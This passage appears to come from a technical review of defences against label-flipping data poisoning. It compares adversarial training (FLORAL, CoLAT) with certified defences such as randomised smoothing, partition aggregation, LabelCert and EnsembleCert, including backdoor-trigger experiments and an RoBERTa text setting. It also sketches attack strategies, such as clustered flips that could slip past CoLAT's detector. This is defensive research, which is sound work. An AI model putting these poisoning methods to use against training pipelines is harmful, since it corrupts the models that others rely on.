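Moon is an artificial dataset of points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents. Bal and colleagues trained on 500 points and flipped the labels of those farthest from a linear classifier's boundary. This attack therefore differed from the one simulated during training and consisted of flips they had described as easy to recognise.

They compared FLORAL with a plain SVM, a small neural network, and the same network trained on slightly altered inputs. The other baselines were the kernel correction of Biggio and colleagues, nearest-neighbour relabelling, a clustering filter called Curie, and K-LID, which weights examples by the local geometry of the data. The table shows test accuracy (%) at the end of training, averaged over five splits of the data.

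| Method | Clean | 5% flipped | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 96.6 | 96.6 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 86.5 | 76.8 |
| Plain SVM | 96.8 | 95.7 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 71.7 |
| Neural network | 96.0 | 92.6 | 85.5 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 64.7 |
| Network trained on altered inputs | 96.4 | 93.7 | 85.3 | 87.1 | 85.3 | 65.5 |
| Kernel correction | 94.0 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 75.8 | 69.3 |
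| Curie | 94.1 | 90.3 | 90.7 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 69.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | 88.1 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| K-LID | 96.6 | 96.4 | 90.7 | 82.6 | 75.5 | 69.0 |

FLORAL scored 5 to 9 points above the plain SVM when at least 15% of labels were flipped, but less than one point above it at 5% and 10%. Bal and colleagues set the parameters of three baselines to match the true poisoning rate, which a real defender would not know. They also tried several simulated budgets for FLORAL and reported results for the best one, which a defender without clean test labels could not identify.

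On the Moon dataset, FLORAL reversed 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels during training. This figure excludes the correct labels that the simulated attacker flipped.

IMDB is a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Bal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the reviews and used its last layer's outputs as features for FLORAL and the other SVM-based methods. They poisoned the labels that most influenced a RoBERTa model trained on clean data. The table again shows final test accuracy (%).

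| Method | Clean | 10% flipped | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 91.1 | 90.4 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 86.4 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 91.1 | 90.3 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 80.5 | 77.2 |
| Plain SVM | 91.1 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 86.6 | 85.8 |
| Kernel correction | 91.1 | 90.3 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 85.2 |
| Curie | 91.1 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 85.9 |
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | 91.1 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 70.6 |
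| K-LID | 91.2 | 90.4 | 88.8 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

With 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL had 86.4% accuracy, while fine-tuned RoBERTa peaked at 77.9% and ended at 77.2%. A plain SVM on the same features scored 85.8%, so adversarial training added only 0.6 points. With 10% flipped, FLORAL and the plain SVM had the same accuracy.

The SVMs' advantage over RoBERTa probably came mostly from their features. The appendices do not explicitly state which labels the feature extractor was trained on, but they describe fine-tuning RoBERTa on the original reviews and mention no separate extractor for each poisoned dataset. If the extractor was trained on clean labels, the SVMs used information that the poisoned RoBERTa models lacked and that a defender with only poisoned labels could not obtain.

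Dey and Islam measured how much this can matter by applying the same nearest-neighbour check to several sets of features after an attack that relabelled dogs as cats. With features from a network trained on the poisoned labels, the check rated a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 97% with DINOv2 features, which are learned without labels, and 99.5% with features learned from clean labels. Dey and Islam used the clean-label features only as a control, since a defender with clean labels would not need the check. A fairer test of FLORAL would use features learned without labels, or fine-tune a new extractor on each poisoned dataset.

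### CoLAT for graphs

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify the points, or nodes, of a graph by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In a citation graph, for example, the nodes are papers, the links are citations and the labels are research topics. Usually only a few nodes have labels, so one wrong label can affect many predictions.

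Their method, CoLAT, trains a classifier alongside a separate detector, which looks for labels that disagree with the graph. The detector uses contrastive learning, which gives related items similar representations and unrelated items different ones. It represents each node i by a vector zᵢ of length 1 and assigns each link a loss of

1 − zᵢ·zⱼ, if the two nodes have the same label

max(0, zᵢ·zⱼ − γ), if their labels differ

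where γ is a margin between 0 and 1. A node's inconsistency score is the average loss over its links. If a node has a similarity of 0.9 to all its neighbours and γ is 0.5, its score is 0.1 when all the labels agree and 0.4 when its own label differs from all the others.

In each pass, CoLAT updates the classifier and the detector on the current labels. It then changes the labels of the k labelled nodes with the highest scores, giving each the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, since that increases the classifier's loss the most. The formula requires a label at both ends of each link, but Cora ML, one of the test graphs, has only 140 labelled training nodes among 2,810. Bissessur and colleagues do not explain how the method handles links to unlabelled nodes.

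They tested CoLAT mainly against two attacks from Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski's *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (2024), which found serious flaws in how earlier work had evaluated label poisoning on graphs. One common flaw was assuming that the defender had clean validation labels. The NTK attack flips labels between two classes, and SMulti flips them among many. The table shows test accuracy (%) on Cora ML. CP is the only baseline designed for flips chosen by an attacker. The other three, PIGNN, RTGNN and CRGNN, address random errors.

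| Method | Clean | NTK, 5% | NTK, 10% | NTK, 30% | SMulti, 10% | SMulti, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.7 | 76.8 | 64.7 | 46.3 | 66.7 | 35.6 |
| PIGNN | 82.4 | 79.9 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 74.5 | 48.9 |
| RTGNN | 63.0 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 43.6 |
| CRGNN | 80.9 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 46.4 | 62.1 | 34.2 |
| CP | 81.2 | 76.6 | 65.6 | 46.6 | 69.7 | 37.6 |
| CoLAT | 83.8 | 83.1 | 77.7 | 53.4 | 78.8 | 67.4 |

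CoLAT also did well on several other graphs, though PIGNN beat it under some SMulti attacks on Citeseer, another citation graph. On a graph of 169,343 papers, more than half of them labelled, CoLAT scored within about 1.5 points of ordinary training when 5% or 10% of the labels were poisoned. Its large gains at low poisoning rates may therefore depend on labels being scarce.

CoLAT's benefit does not come simply from cleaning the labels. In one run on Cora ML with 28 poisoned labels, it corrected 10 (36%), moved 7 to another wrong class and made 13 correct labels wrong. The number of wrong labels rose from 28 to 31, yet test accuracy improved by 12 points. In another run it corrected none, and accuracy still improved by 10 points.

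The repeated updates and the choice of which nodes to flip both matter. With 20% of the Cora ML labels poisoned by SMulti, CoLAT gained about 26 points over ordinary training, while using the detector once to correct labels before training gained only 8 points. Flipping the most consistent nodes instead of the least consistent ones made the classifier worse than ordinary training in most tests.

The detector assumes that linked nodes usually belong to the same class. On a graph of Amazon products where this is often false, CoLAT lowered accuracy on clean labels from 44.1% to 38.9%.

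### Choosing a budget and recognising a mismatch

The simulated budget can reasonably start at the largest number of flips in the threat statement. On the Moon dataset, small budgets worked best with clean labels, because the simulated flips reduce accuracy. Larger budgets worked best under heavier poisoning. Bissessur and colleagues tried budgets of 3%, 5% and 10% and chose between them by validation accuracy, which poisoned validation labels can distort.

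The computing resources FLORAL needs grow with the square of the dataset's size. For 50,000 images, the similarities between all pairs would fill about 10 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the IMDB experiments ran for 1,000 rounds on 20,000 reviews. A version for many classes trains one SVM per class and draws the new labels at random from a preset distribution. With ten equally likely classes, changing a wrong label would restore the correct one only one time in nine. CoLAT needs far fewer computing resources because it compares only linked nodes. On a graph of 34,493 physicists, it took 7.7 seconds to train, compared with 4.2 seconds for ordinary training.

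Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL may work less well against attacks unlike the one it simulates. When Xiao and colleagues' ALFA attack flipped 10% of the Moon labels, FLORAL ended with 90.2% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for nearest-neighbour relabelling. Under the ALFA-tilt variant, FLORAL's accuracy peaked at 97.1% and then fell to 92.8%. A defender could notice such a fall by tracking accuracy on a small trusted set.

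Neither paper tested label-only backdoors. As with tuning regularisation, the trusted set would need extra examples from small groups to reveal a targeted attack.

Bissessur and colleagues did not test CoLAT against an attacker who knew how it worked, and argue that such an attack would require a lot of computation. But a cruder attack might be enough, in which the attacker gives the same wrong label to a group of closely linked nodes. This would keep their inconsistency scores low and make the detector more likely to select any correctly labelled nodes among them.

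## Proving robustness by voting and by random relabelling

Unlike adversarial training, randomised smoothing and partition aggregation provide proof that a prediction will survive an attack. Randomised smoothing predicts the majority outcome over many random alterations of the training labels, and partition aggregation takes a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. Their proofs hold for random label errors and for flips chosen by an attacker who knows the images, the labels and the defence.

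### What a certificate guarantees

Each prediction's certificate covers up to r label flips. The defender computes r from the recorded labels, which may already include flips. If the attacker flipped no more than r labels, a model trained on the clean labels would have made the same prediction. The certificate does not show whether an attack took place.

A certified answer can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with an r of at least a given number of flips. A model that always answers "dog" has an unlimited r for every image and a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10, so a score of 10% on that dataset doesn't show that a model is useful.

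Researchers usually measure certified accuracy with clean training labels. Certified accuracy can be lower when the labels are already poisoned, because earlier flips use up some of the margin. A prediction that clean labels would certify for 250 flips may be certified for only 150 more after an attacker has made 100.

Certified accuracy also allows the attacker to choose a different set of changes for each test image, up to the full limit each time. Suppose flipping one training label could make the model misclassify either of two test images, but no single flip could make it misclassify both. Certified accuracy at one flip is then 0%, although any real attack with one flip would leave at least one image correctly classified. Wang, Levine and Feizi measured this gap for a vote of 50 models on CIFAR-10 in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*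 (2022). With one change to the training data, they could certify 67.9% of test images individually, while overall accuracy could not fall below 68.8%.

### Randomised smoothing over labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) produced the first certificates for individual predictions against any kind of data poisoning. In a two-class problem such as telling dogs from cats, the method flips each training label independently with probability q, trains a classifier on the result and uses it to classify a new image. The method's final prediction is the answer with the higher probability, p, over all possible random flips.

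A few extra flips can change the probability of any particular training set only by a limited factor. Suppose q is 0.4. A label recorded as "dog" enters training as "dog" 60% of the time, and if an attacker changes it to "cat", it still enters as "dog" 40% of the time. Each flip therefore changes the probability of a training set by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and r flips change it by at most 1.5ʳ. If the less likely answer had a probability of 0.001, 15 flips could raise it to no more than 0.44, so the prediction would not change.

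That calculation is too pessimistic, because the factor reaches 1.5ʳ only when all r attacked labels come out in the pattern that suits the attacker best. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use the average logarithm of the factor, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The prediction is then safe for any r up to

ln(4p(1 − p)) / [ 2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q)) ]

With p = 0.999 and q = 0.4, the formula certifies 34 flips. An exact calculation certifies about twice as many but can take a long time to prepare.

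More noise reduces the effect of each label the attacker flips, but it also hides the correct labels and so lowers p. At q = 0.5 the attacker's flips have no effect, because the labels are completely random and the classifier can't learn anything from them.

### Avoiding thousands of training runs

Estimating p by training thousands of classifiers on randomly altered labels would be slow, and it could not show that p is close enough to 1. On CIFAR-10 with q = 1.2%, the ten-class version of the formula certifies 175 flips only if the chance of a different answer is below one in 10⁹⁹¹.

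Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a least-squares classifier, which treats the labels as the numbers 0 and 1 and fits a linear function of fixed features to them. Its score for a new image is a weighted sum of the n training labels,

α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ

and it predicts class 1 if the score is at least 1/2. The weights depend on the images but not on the labels, so random relabelling only changes the terms of a sum. A standard result, the Chernoff inequality, limits the chance that such a sum falls on the wrong side:

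P(score ≤ 1/2) ≤ e^(t/2) · [product over i of the average of e^(−tαᵢyᵢ)]

This holds for every positive t, and a quick search finds the t that gives the lowest limit. The method therefore involves no actual randomness, and its certificates have no chance of failure. When there are more than two classes, the method compares them in pairs.

The features must not depend on the poisoned labels. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues took them from SimCLR, a method that learns from unlabelled images. To tell dogs from fish, they used features from a network trained on ImageNet with all dog and fish images removed. The table gives certified accuracy (%).

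| Dataset | Training labels | q | 1 flip | 10 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 13,007 | 30% | 94.0 | 93.2 | 89.2 |
| All ten digits | 60,000 | 1.25% | 56.9 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1.2% | 71.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 0.01% | 89.5 | 86.7 | 51.7 |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 1% | 62.8 | 59.8 | 53.9 |

On the 1s and 7s, the method's accuracy without an attack was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. A simple attack with 1,000 flips reduced the undefended network to 15.0%, while smoothing certified 57.3% with q at 30% and 66.7% with q at 47.5%. However, the higher noise certified only 72.9% even at a single flip. On dogs and fish, 23 flips were enough to change the undefended network's answer for more than 99% of test images, while smoothing certified 81.3% at the same number of flips.

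The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker. Certified accuracy fell to 50% at 175 flips and to 12% at 400, and 12% is barely above the score of a model that always gives the same answer. (The paper's text gives q as 12% for the 175-flip result, but its detailed results fit 1.2%.) These guarantees fall far short of covering the 1,000 flips in the running example.

### Partition aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, more than doubled the figure of 175 with a simpler idea. Their method for label flips has four steps:

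1. Sort the training images by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and deal them out into k parts of equal size.
2. Learn features from all the images without using any labels.
3. Train one classifier per part, using the shared features and only that part's labels.
4. Give a new image to all k classifiers and predict the class with the most votes.

An attacker who changes a label cannot move the image to another part, so one flip affects one classifier. At worst, that classifier switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction is therefore safe for

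r = (n₁ − n₂)/2

flips, rounded down. (If a tie would go to the runner-up, the defender first subtracts one from the gap.) With 1,000 parts, 700 votes for dog and 200 for cat, the certificate covers about 250 flips. Even a unanimous vote covers only 500.

The proof holds only if training is repeatable, because otherwise a classifier might change its vote even when no label was flipped. Levine and Feizi therefore fix the order of the images and the random seeds. The proof also assumes that the attacker can't alter the images, because all the classifiers share the same features and altered images might influence every vote at once.

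The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, again with SimCLR features. The median is the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%. The training times are for a single graphics processor and exclude the time needed to learn the features.

| Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified flips | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
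| 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
| 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

Increasing the number of parts from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than two points, because the classifiers make different mistakes and the vote corrects many of them. But good features are essential. When Levine and Feizi trained each network from scratch on its own part, which is necessary if the attacker can also alter images, a vote of 1,000 networks reached only 44.5% accuracy.

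A defender would need at least 2,000 parts to certify any prediction against 1,000 flips. With exactly 2,000, each part would have 25 labels and every classifier would have to agree. With 5,000 parts, a lead of 2,000 votes would be enough, but each classifier would have to learn ten classes from ten labels.

Such tiny parts can work when the features already separate the classes. For handwritten 1s and 7s, Levine and Feizi sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, then gave each of 13,007 classifiers the label of a single image. Each classifier predicts that label for new images in the same cluster and the opposite label for the rest. The vote was right for 95.5% of test images, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the total. Nearly half the labels can be wrong because they are needed only to identify which cluster is which digit.

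### Overlapping parts and run-off votes

The certificate assumes that every flip turns a vote for the winner into one for the runner-up. Finite aggregation, which Wang, Levine and Feizi introduced, makes this worst case less damaging. It divides the data into k × d small buckets and copies each bucket into d of k × d overlapping training sets. Each model still trains on about 1/k of the data, but there are d times as many models.

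Poisoning a bucket now affects a known group of d models, some of which may not have voted for the winner. Suppose 10 of the 16 models trained on a bucket vote for dog, 4 for cat and 2 for other classes. If all 16 switched to cat, the gap between dog and cat would narrow by 22 votes, compared with 32 if all of them had voted for dog. The defender adds up these reductions, starting with the most damaging bucket, to find how many buckets the attacker would need.

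On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, this raised certified accuracy at ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3% but required 32 times as much training. Accuracy without an attack stayed at about 70%. Wang and colleagues counted insertions and deletions of images, but their buckets depend only on pixels, so a label flip also affects just one bucket.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead changes how the votes are counted, which needs no extra training. The two classes with the most votes go to a second round, where each model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose that 450 of 1,000 models vote for dog, 350 for cat and the rest for other classes. An ordinary vote certifies the prediction against about 50 flipped labels. If 140 of the remaining 200 models prefer dog to cat, dog wins the run-off by 590 to 410, and the wider gap certifies the prediction against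 about 90.

A run-off also gives the attacker new options, such as pushing dog into third place in the first round or lifting a different class into the run-off. The defender has to work out how many labels the attacker must change for each option, and can certify the prediction only against attacks that change fewer labels than the smallest of these numbers. Accuracy without an attack falls slightly, because models that are unsure about an image now take part in the decision.

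With k = 250, adding a run-off to finite aggregation raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 4.7 points. A run-off with separate parts sometimes beat finite aggregation at large budgets, and its models took about 3 hours to train instead of 47. Rezaei and colleagues report a much larger gain from training 32 models on each of 50 parts, averaging their scores within each part and then holding a run-off. At 20 changes, this method certified 47.6% of test images, compared with 19.9% for finite aggregation with the same number of models. Most of the gain must come from the averaging, since adding the run-off to averaging gained at most 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. With 16 models per part, the lead over finite aggregation was only 7.6 points, so a defender should not count on the larger gain.

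These refinements used networks trained from scratch. None can certify more than k/2 flips, so they would add little to a vote like that of the 50 classifiers with SimCLR features, whose median of 25 certified flips is already the maximum.

### Choosing the number of parts

The number of models, k, must be at least twice the number of flips to be certified, and larger still if the votes are likely to be split. It also has a maximum, because each model needs enough labels to learn from. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) suggests training a few single models on small fractions of the data. If a model trained on 1/k of the data is accurate enough, a vote of k such models should be too. This amounts to estimating N/n, the ratio in the lethal dose conjecture of the dataset's size to the number of examples a learner needs.

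The tests used 1.28 million small ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, without shared features. A single network was right 52.5% of the time. Accuracy fell to 35.9% when the data was split into three parts and to 18.3% with 16, even though 16 parts can certify at most eight changes. Data with so many classes can't be split into many parts without a large loss of accuracy.

The computing time was more manageable. A network that learns from less data can be smaller, so Wang and Feizi divided the width of each layer by the square root of k. Training all 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large one, but classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14. With shared features, prediction takes less computation, because the defender runs the large network once per image and the voters are only linear classifiers.

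Splitting works badly when labels are scarce. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, found that dividing the training labels of the Cora ML citation graph into 281 parts left about four labels in each, fewer than the seven classes. Using only 80 parts already reduced accuracy from 79% to about 40%. To compensate, they create pseudo-labels within each part by spreading its labels along the graph's links and then adding the model's most confident predictions. The certificate still holds because a flipped label can affect only the pseudo-labels in its own part.

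### Small groups and larger attacks

Suppose a breed has 300 training images, and the vote certifies the answer "dog" for a new photograph of that breed against up to 300 label flips. An attacker could relabel the entire breed as cats without changing that answer. As with differential privacy, the guarantee also limits the influence of correct labels. If the animals really were cats, correcting all 300 labels to "cat" would not change the answer either.

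A certificate for an image with a backdoor trigger guarantees that the flipped labels did not cause the model's answer, but the trigger might mislead even a model trained on clean labels. The FLIP backdoor with 1,000 flips and the clustered attack both exceed the limit of a 1,000-part vote.

An attack beyond the limit can still fail. If the 1,000 flips of the clustered attack were spread evenly over 1,000 parts, each classifier would be trained on about one dog labelled "cat" and four labelled "dog". It might well classify the targeted dogs correctly, though this isn't guaranteed.

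Wang and Feizi found that voting helped against some backdoor attacks that poisoned far more images than the certificates covered. They planted triggers in training images and changed the labels. With 1,281 poisoned images and a single-pixel trigger, the attack succeeded on 67.4% of test images against one network and 0.35% against a vote of 16 networks. With a large black square as the trigger, it succeeded 99% of the time against both. They explain the difference by how many poisoned examples a network needs to learn the trigger. Splitting the data leaves the share of poisoned images unchanged but reduces the number each network sees, so voting defeats only triggers that are hard to learn.

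The certificates don't account for this resistance because they are calculated as if one flip were always enough to change a classifier's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many flips each classifier can withstand, which can certify robustness to more flips with far fewer parts.

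## Proving robustness from knowledge of how a model trains

Voting certificates assume that one flipped label can change a model's vote, which is plausible for a model trained on ten labels but much less so for one trained on 5,000. If CIFAR-10 is split into ten parts, a voting certificate can never exceed five flips, even if it would take dozens to change any one model's answer. White-box certificates instead use the training procedure to calculate how many flips a model can withstand. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did this for votes of very wide neural networks, whose training follows a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

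### The neural tangent kernel

Suppose a network with one output f takes a small training step on an image x′. The step moves the parameters along the gradient ∇f(x′), so the output for another image x changes in proportion to the inner product of ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′). When the two gradients point in similar directions, the label of one image strongly affects the prediction for the other. The neural tangent kernel is the average of this inner product over the random starting parameters:

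Q(x, x′) = E[ ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) ]

In an ordinary network, the inner products change as the parameters change. They change less as the layers get wider, and at infinite width the kernel describes all of training exactly. An infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer's weights makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM) that uses Q as its kernel. With a squared-error loss instead, its predictions match those of kernel ridge regression.

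Training this SVM means finding a weight αᵢ between 0 and C for each example, so as to minimise

½ ΣᵢΣⱼ yᵢyⱼαᵢαⱼQᵢⱼ − Σᵢ αᵢ

The SVM then classifies x by the sign of Σᵢ αᵢyᵢQ(x, xᵢ). C limits how much any one example can count, so a small C means strong regularisation.

The kernel depends on the images and the architecture but not on the labels, so it is known exactly even when an attacker flips labels. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) had used the same equivalence against attackers who alter the inputs. Altering the inputs also changes the kernel, and the researchers could only bound that change, so their certificates may fail to certify predictions that are in fact safe.

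### LabelCert

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced LabelCert, the first exact certificate for neural networks against poisoning. LabelCert solves the nested problem that Xiao and colleagues' ALFA attack only approximated, in which the attacker picks the flips and the SVM then trains on them. Because SVM training is a convex problem, a short list of equations and inequalities determines its solution. LabelCert replaces the training step with these conditions, leaving a single optimisation over both the flips and the weights.

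Each labelled example adds three yes-or-no variables, which record whether the attacker flips its label, whether its weight is zero and whether its weight is C. The other difficulty is products such as label times weight, but because a label is always +1 or −1, LabelCert can replace each product with linear inequalities that have exactly the same solutions. This gives a mixed-integer linear program, a standard problem for which good solvers exist. The solver finds the lowest score that the original prediction could have after any permitted set of flips. If that score is above zero, the prediction is safe. Otherwise, the solver has found an attack that works.

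A collective version looks for the one set of flips that changes the most test predictions. Certified accuracy overstates the damage because it lets the attacker choose a different set of flips for every test input. The difference can be large. On a two-class version of the Cora ML citation graph with 20 labelled papers, four flips chosen for a particular prediction were enough to change it, in every network Sabanayagam and colleagues tested. But when one set of four flips had to serve for all predictions, more than 40% of them stayed the same in each of the graph networks compared this way.

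An exact certificate also lets us compare architectures fairly, since a low figure can't result from a loose proof. The table shows the percentage of predictions that survive the worst single attack on 10% of the labels. The baseline is a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common kind of graph neural network. SGC is a GCN without its non-linear activation function, and APPNP spreads information along links much as Google's PageRank does. The multilayer perceptron ignores the links.

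| Network | Cora ML, two classes | Citeseer, two classes | Synthetic graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 55.6 | 50.0 | 67.0 |
| SGC | 63.2 | 50.4 | 88.9 |
| GCN with skip connections | 58.0 | 59.2 | 82.0 |
| APPNP | 62.4 | 50.8 | 60.8 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 44.0 | 43.2 | 50.7 |

No network was the most robust on every graph. Over all the datasets and budgets, SGC ranked above the GCN, so removing the non-linearity seems not to reduce robustness and may improve it. Adding layers to networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, had little effect or made them less robust. Using more of the graph's structure improved robustness up to medium budgets but reduced it at larger ones. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached about 12 points on the two citation graphs.

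The damage also levelled off unexpectedly. On Cora ML, SGC and APPNP each lost about 26 points when the number of flips rose from one to two, but only 0.8 points when it rose from four to five. Sabanayagam and colleagues could produce such plateaus by making a synthetic graph denser, but the multilayer perceptron showed one too, so the graph's links can't fully explain them.

LabelCert's running time can grow exponentially with the number of labels, so in practice it can handle only a few hundred. CIFAR-10 would need 150,000 yes-or-no variables and about 2.5 billion continuous ones. Gosch and colleagues' voting method with pseudo-labels scales to graphs with many more labels and works with any architecture, but its certificates depend on the one-flip assumption.

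### ScaLabelCert

Most of LabelCert's work goes into tracking how the weights αᵢ respond to changed labels. ScaLabelCert, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids this by regularising the SVM so strongly that the weights don't respond at all. They proved that if

C · Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| ≤ 1

for every training example i, then every weight equals C, whatever the labels are. An SVM keeps raising an example's weight until the example's score reaches 1 on the side of its label or the weight reaches C. Under this condition, no score could exceed 1 even if all the training examples pulled in the same direction, so every weight goes to C. The hinge loss then behaves like the unhinged loss of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, in that every label pulls with the same force throughout training.

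The prediction is now the sign of Σᵢ yᵢQ(x, xᵢ), a vote among all the training labels, weighted by similarity. An example's contribution is its term in this sum, counted as positive if it supports the current prediction. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so it lowers the total of the contributions by twice the flipped example's contribution. The best attack flips the labels with the largest contributions first, because no other set of the same size lowers the total further.

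Suppose six training examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 10. Flipping the label of one example that contributes 3 lowers the total to 4, and the prediction stays the same. If the attacker also flips the other, the total falls to −2 and the prediction changes, so the certificate covers one flip. For a real dataset, the defender only has to sort the contributions from largest to smallest and add them up until the sum exceeds half the total.

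With more than two classes, each class's score is the summed similarity of the images that carry its label. Relabelling a dog image as a cat moves its similarity from the dog score to the cat score, which narrows the gap between them by twice that similarity. Relabelling a frog image as a cat only adds to the cat score, so the gap narrows by just the frog image's similarity. The defender counts the label flips that each rival class would need to overtake the winner, and the smallest count gives the exact certificate.

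The same count works for kernel ridge regression once the defender replaces the similarities with the entries of

(Q + λI)⁻¹ q

where Q holds the similarities between all pairs of training images, I is the identity matrix and q lists the similarities between the new image and each training image. These entries don't depend on the labels either. The least-squares classifier of Rosenfeld and colleagues has the same property, but they certified it through random relabelling, whereas ScaLabelCert counts the flips directly.

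In the clustered attack, the outcome depends on how similar the targeted kind of photograph is to the dogs outside the group. Suppose a new photograph of that kind has a similarity of 1 to the 1,200 dogs in the group, 0.5 to the other 3,800 dogs and 0.3 to the 5,000 cats. With clean labels, dog leads cat by 3,100 to 1,500, and the attacker must flip 801 labels within the group. If the similarity to the other dogs is 0.7 instead, dog leads by 3,860 to 1,500 and the attacker must flip 1,181, which is more than the budget allows.

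### EnsembleCert

EnsembleCert applies these counts to a vote among models. For each model and class, it uses the smallest number of flips that would make the model choose that class. Computing this number exactly is impractical when there are many classes, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds, which were nearly equal in their tests.

The attacker then has to close the gap between the winner and a rival with as few label flips as possible. Changing a model's vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two. Changing it from the winner to some other class closes the gap by one and may take fewer flips. Changing a vote for neither into a vote for the rival also closes the gap by one. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which each model offers a few options that take different numbers of flips and close the gap by different amounts. The time to solve it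 grows only with the square of the number of models.

For example, suppose ten models choose between dog and cat, seven vote for dog, and ties go to dog. The attacker has to change three dog votes to cat. An ordinary voting certificate assumes that one flipped label can change a model's vote, so it covers two flips. If the three least robust of the seven models need 20, 25 and 30 flips to switch to cat, the attacker needs 75 and the certificate covers 74.

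The gain can be large enough that using fewer parts certifies more flips, contrary to the usual advice to split the data finely. Using kernel regression on CIFAR-10 with λ = 100, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, with λ = 0.1, the medians were 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. All four medians cover only the test images that the vote classified correctly.

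The pattern depends on the regularisation. At λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a few flips could overturn even a model trained on a large part, so the one-flip assumption was nearly right and the median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5.

The comparison of 219 with 173 flips also holds the type of model fixed, so ten strongly regularised models can beat 1,000 of the same kind. But these ten did not beat the best ordinary vote at the median. Levine and Feizi's vote of 1,000 classifiers, which also used SimCLR features, had a median of 392 flips over all test images, including those it misclassified.

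At larger budgets, a single model trained on all the data did better than a vote among models trained on separate parts. One strongly regularised SVM trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels kept a non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, the whole budget of the running example, while a 1,000-part vote cannot certify any prediction beyond 500 flips. On handwritten 1s and 7s, a single kernel regression model still had a certified accuracy of close to 80% at the point where the best ensemble fell to zero. Single models probably did better because an attacker facing a vote can narrowly change the predictions of just over half the models and ignore the rest, whereas in a single model every correct label adds to the same total.

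Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not try kernel regression with a single model on CIFAR-10, because that needs the similarities between all pairs of training images. Fewer parts make certification quicker. With the SVM, it took about 5 seconds per CIFAR-10 test image for 50 parts and just under two minutes for 500.

### Accuracy, features and finite width

Such strong regularisation could reduce accuracy on clean data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues varied C in cross-validation and describe the accuracy at small values as competitive. Below the threshold in their theorem, accuracy doesn't change, because C only rescales the scores. On MNIST the threshold was in the hundreds, so the condition was hardly restrictive. The defender can compute the threshold from the images alone, so the attacker can't influence it. If the defender instead chose λ by accuracy on the recorded labels, flipped labels could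 change the model in a way the certificate doesn't cover.

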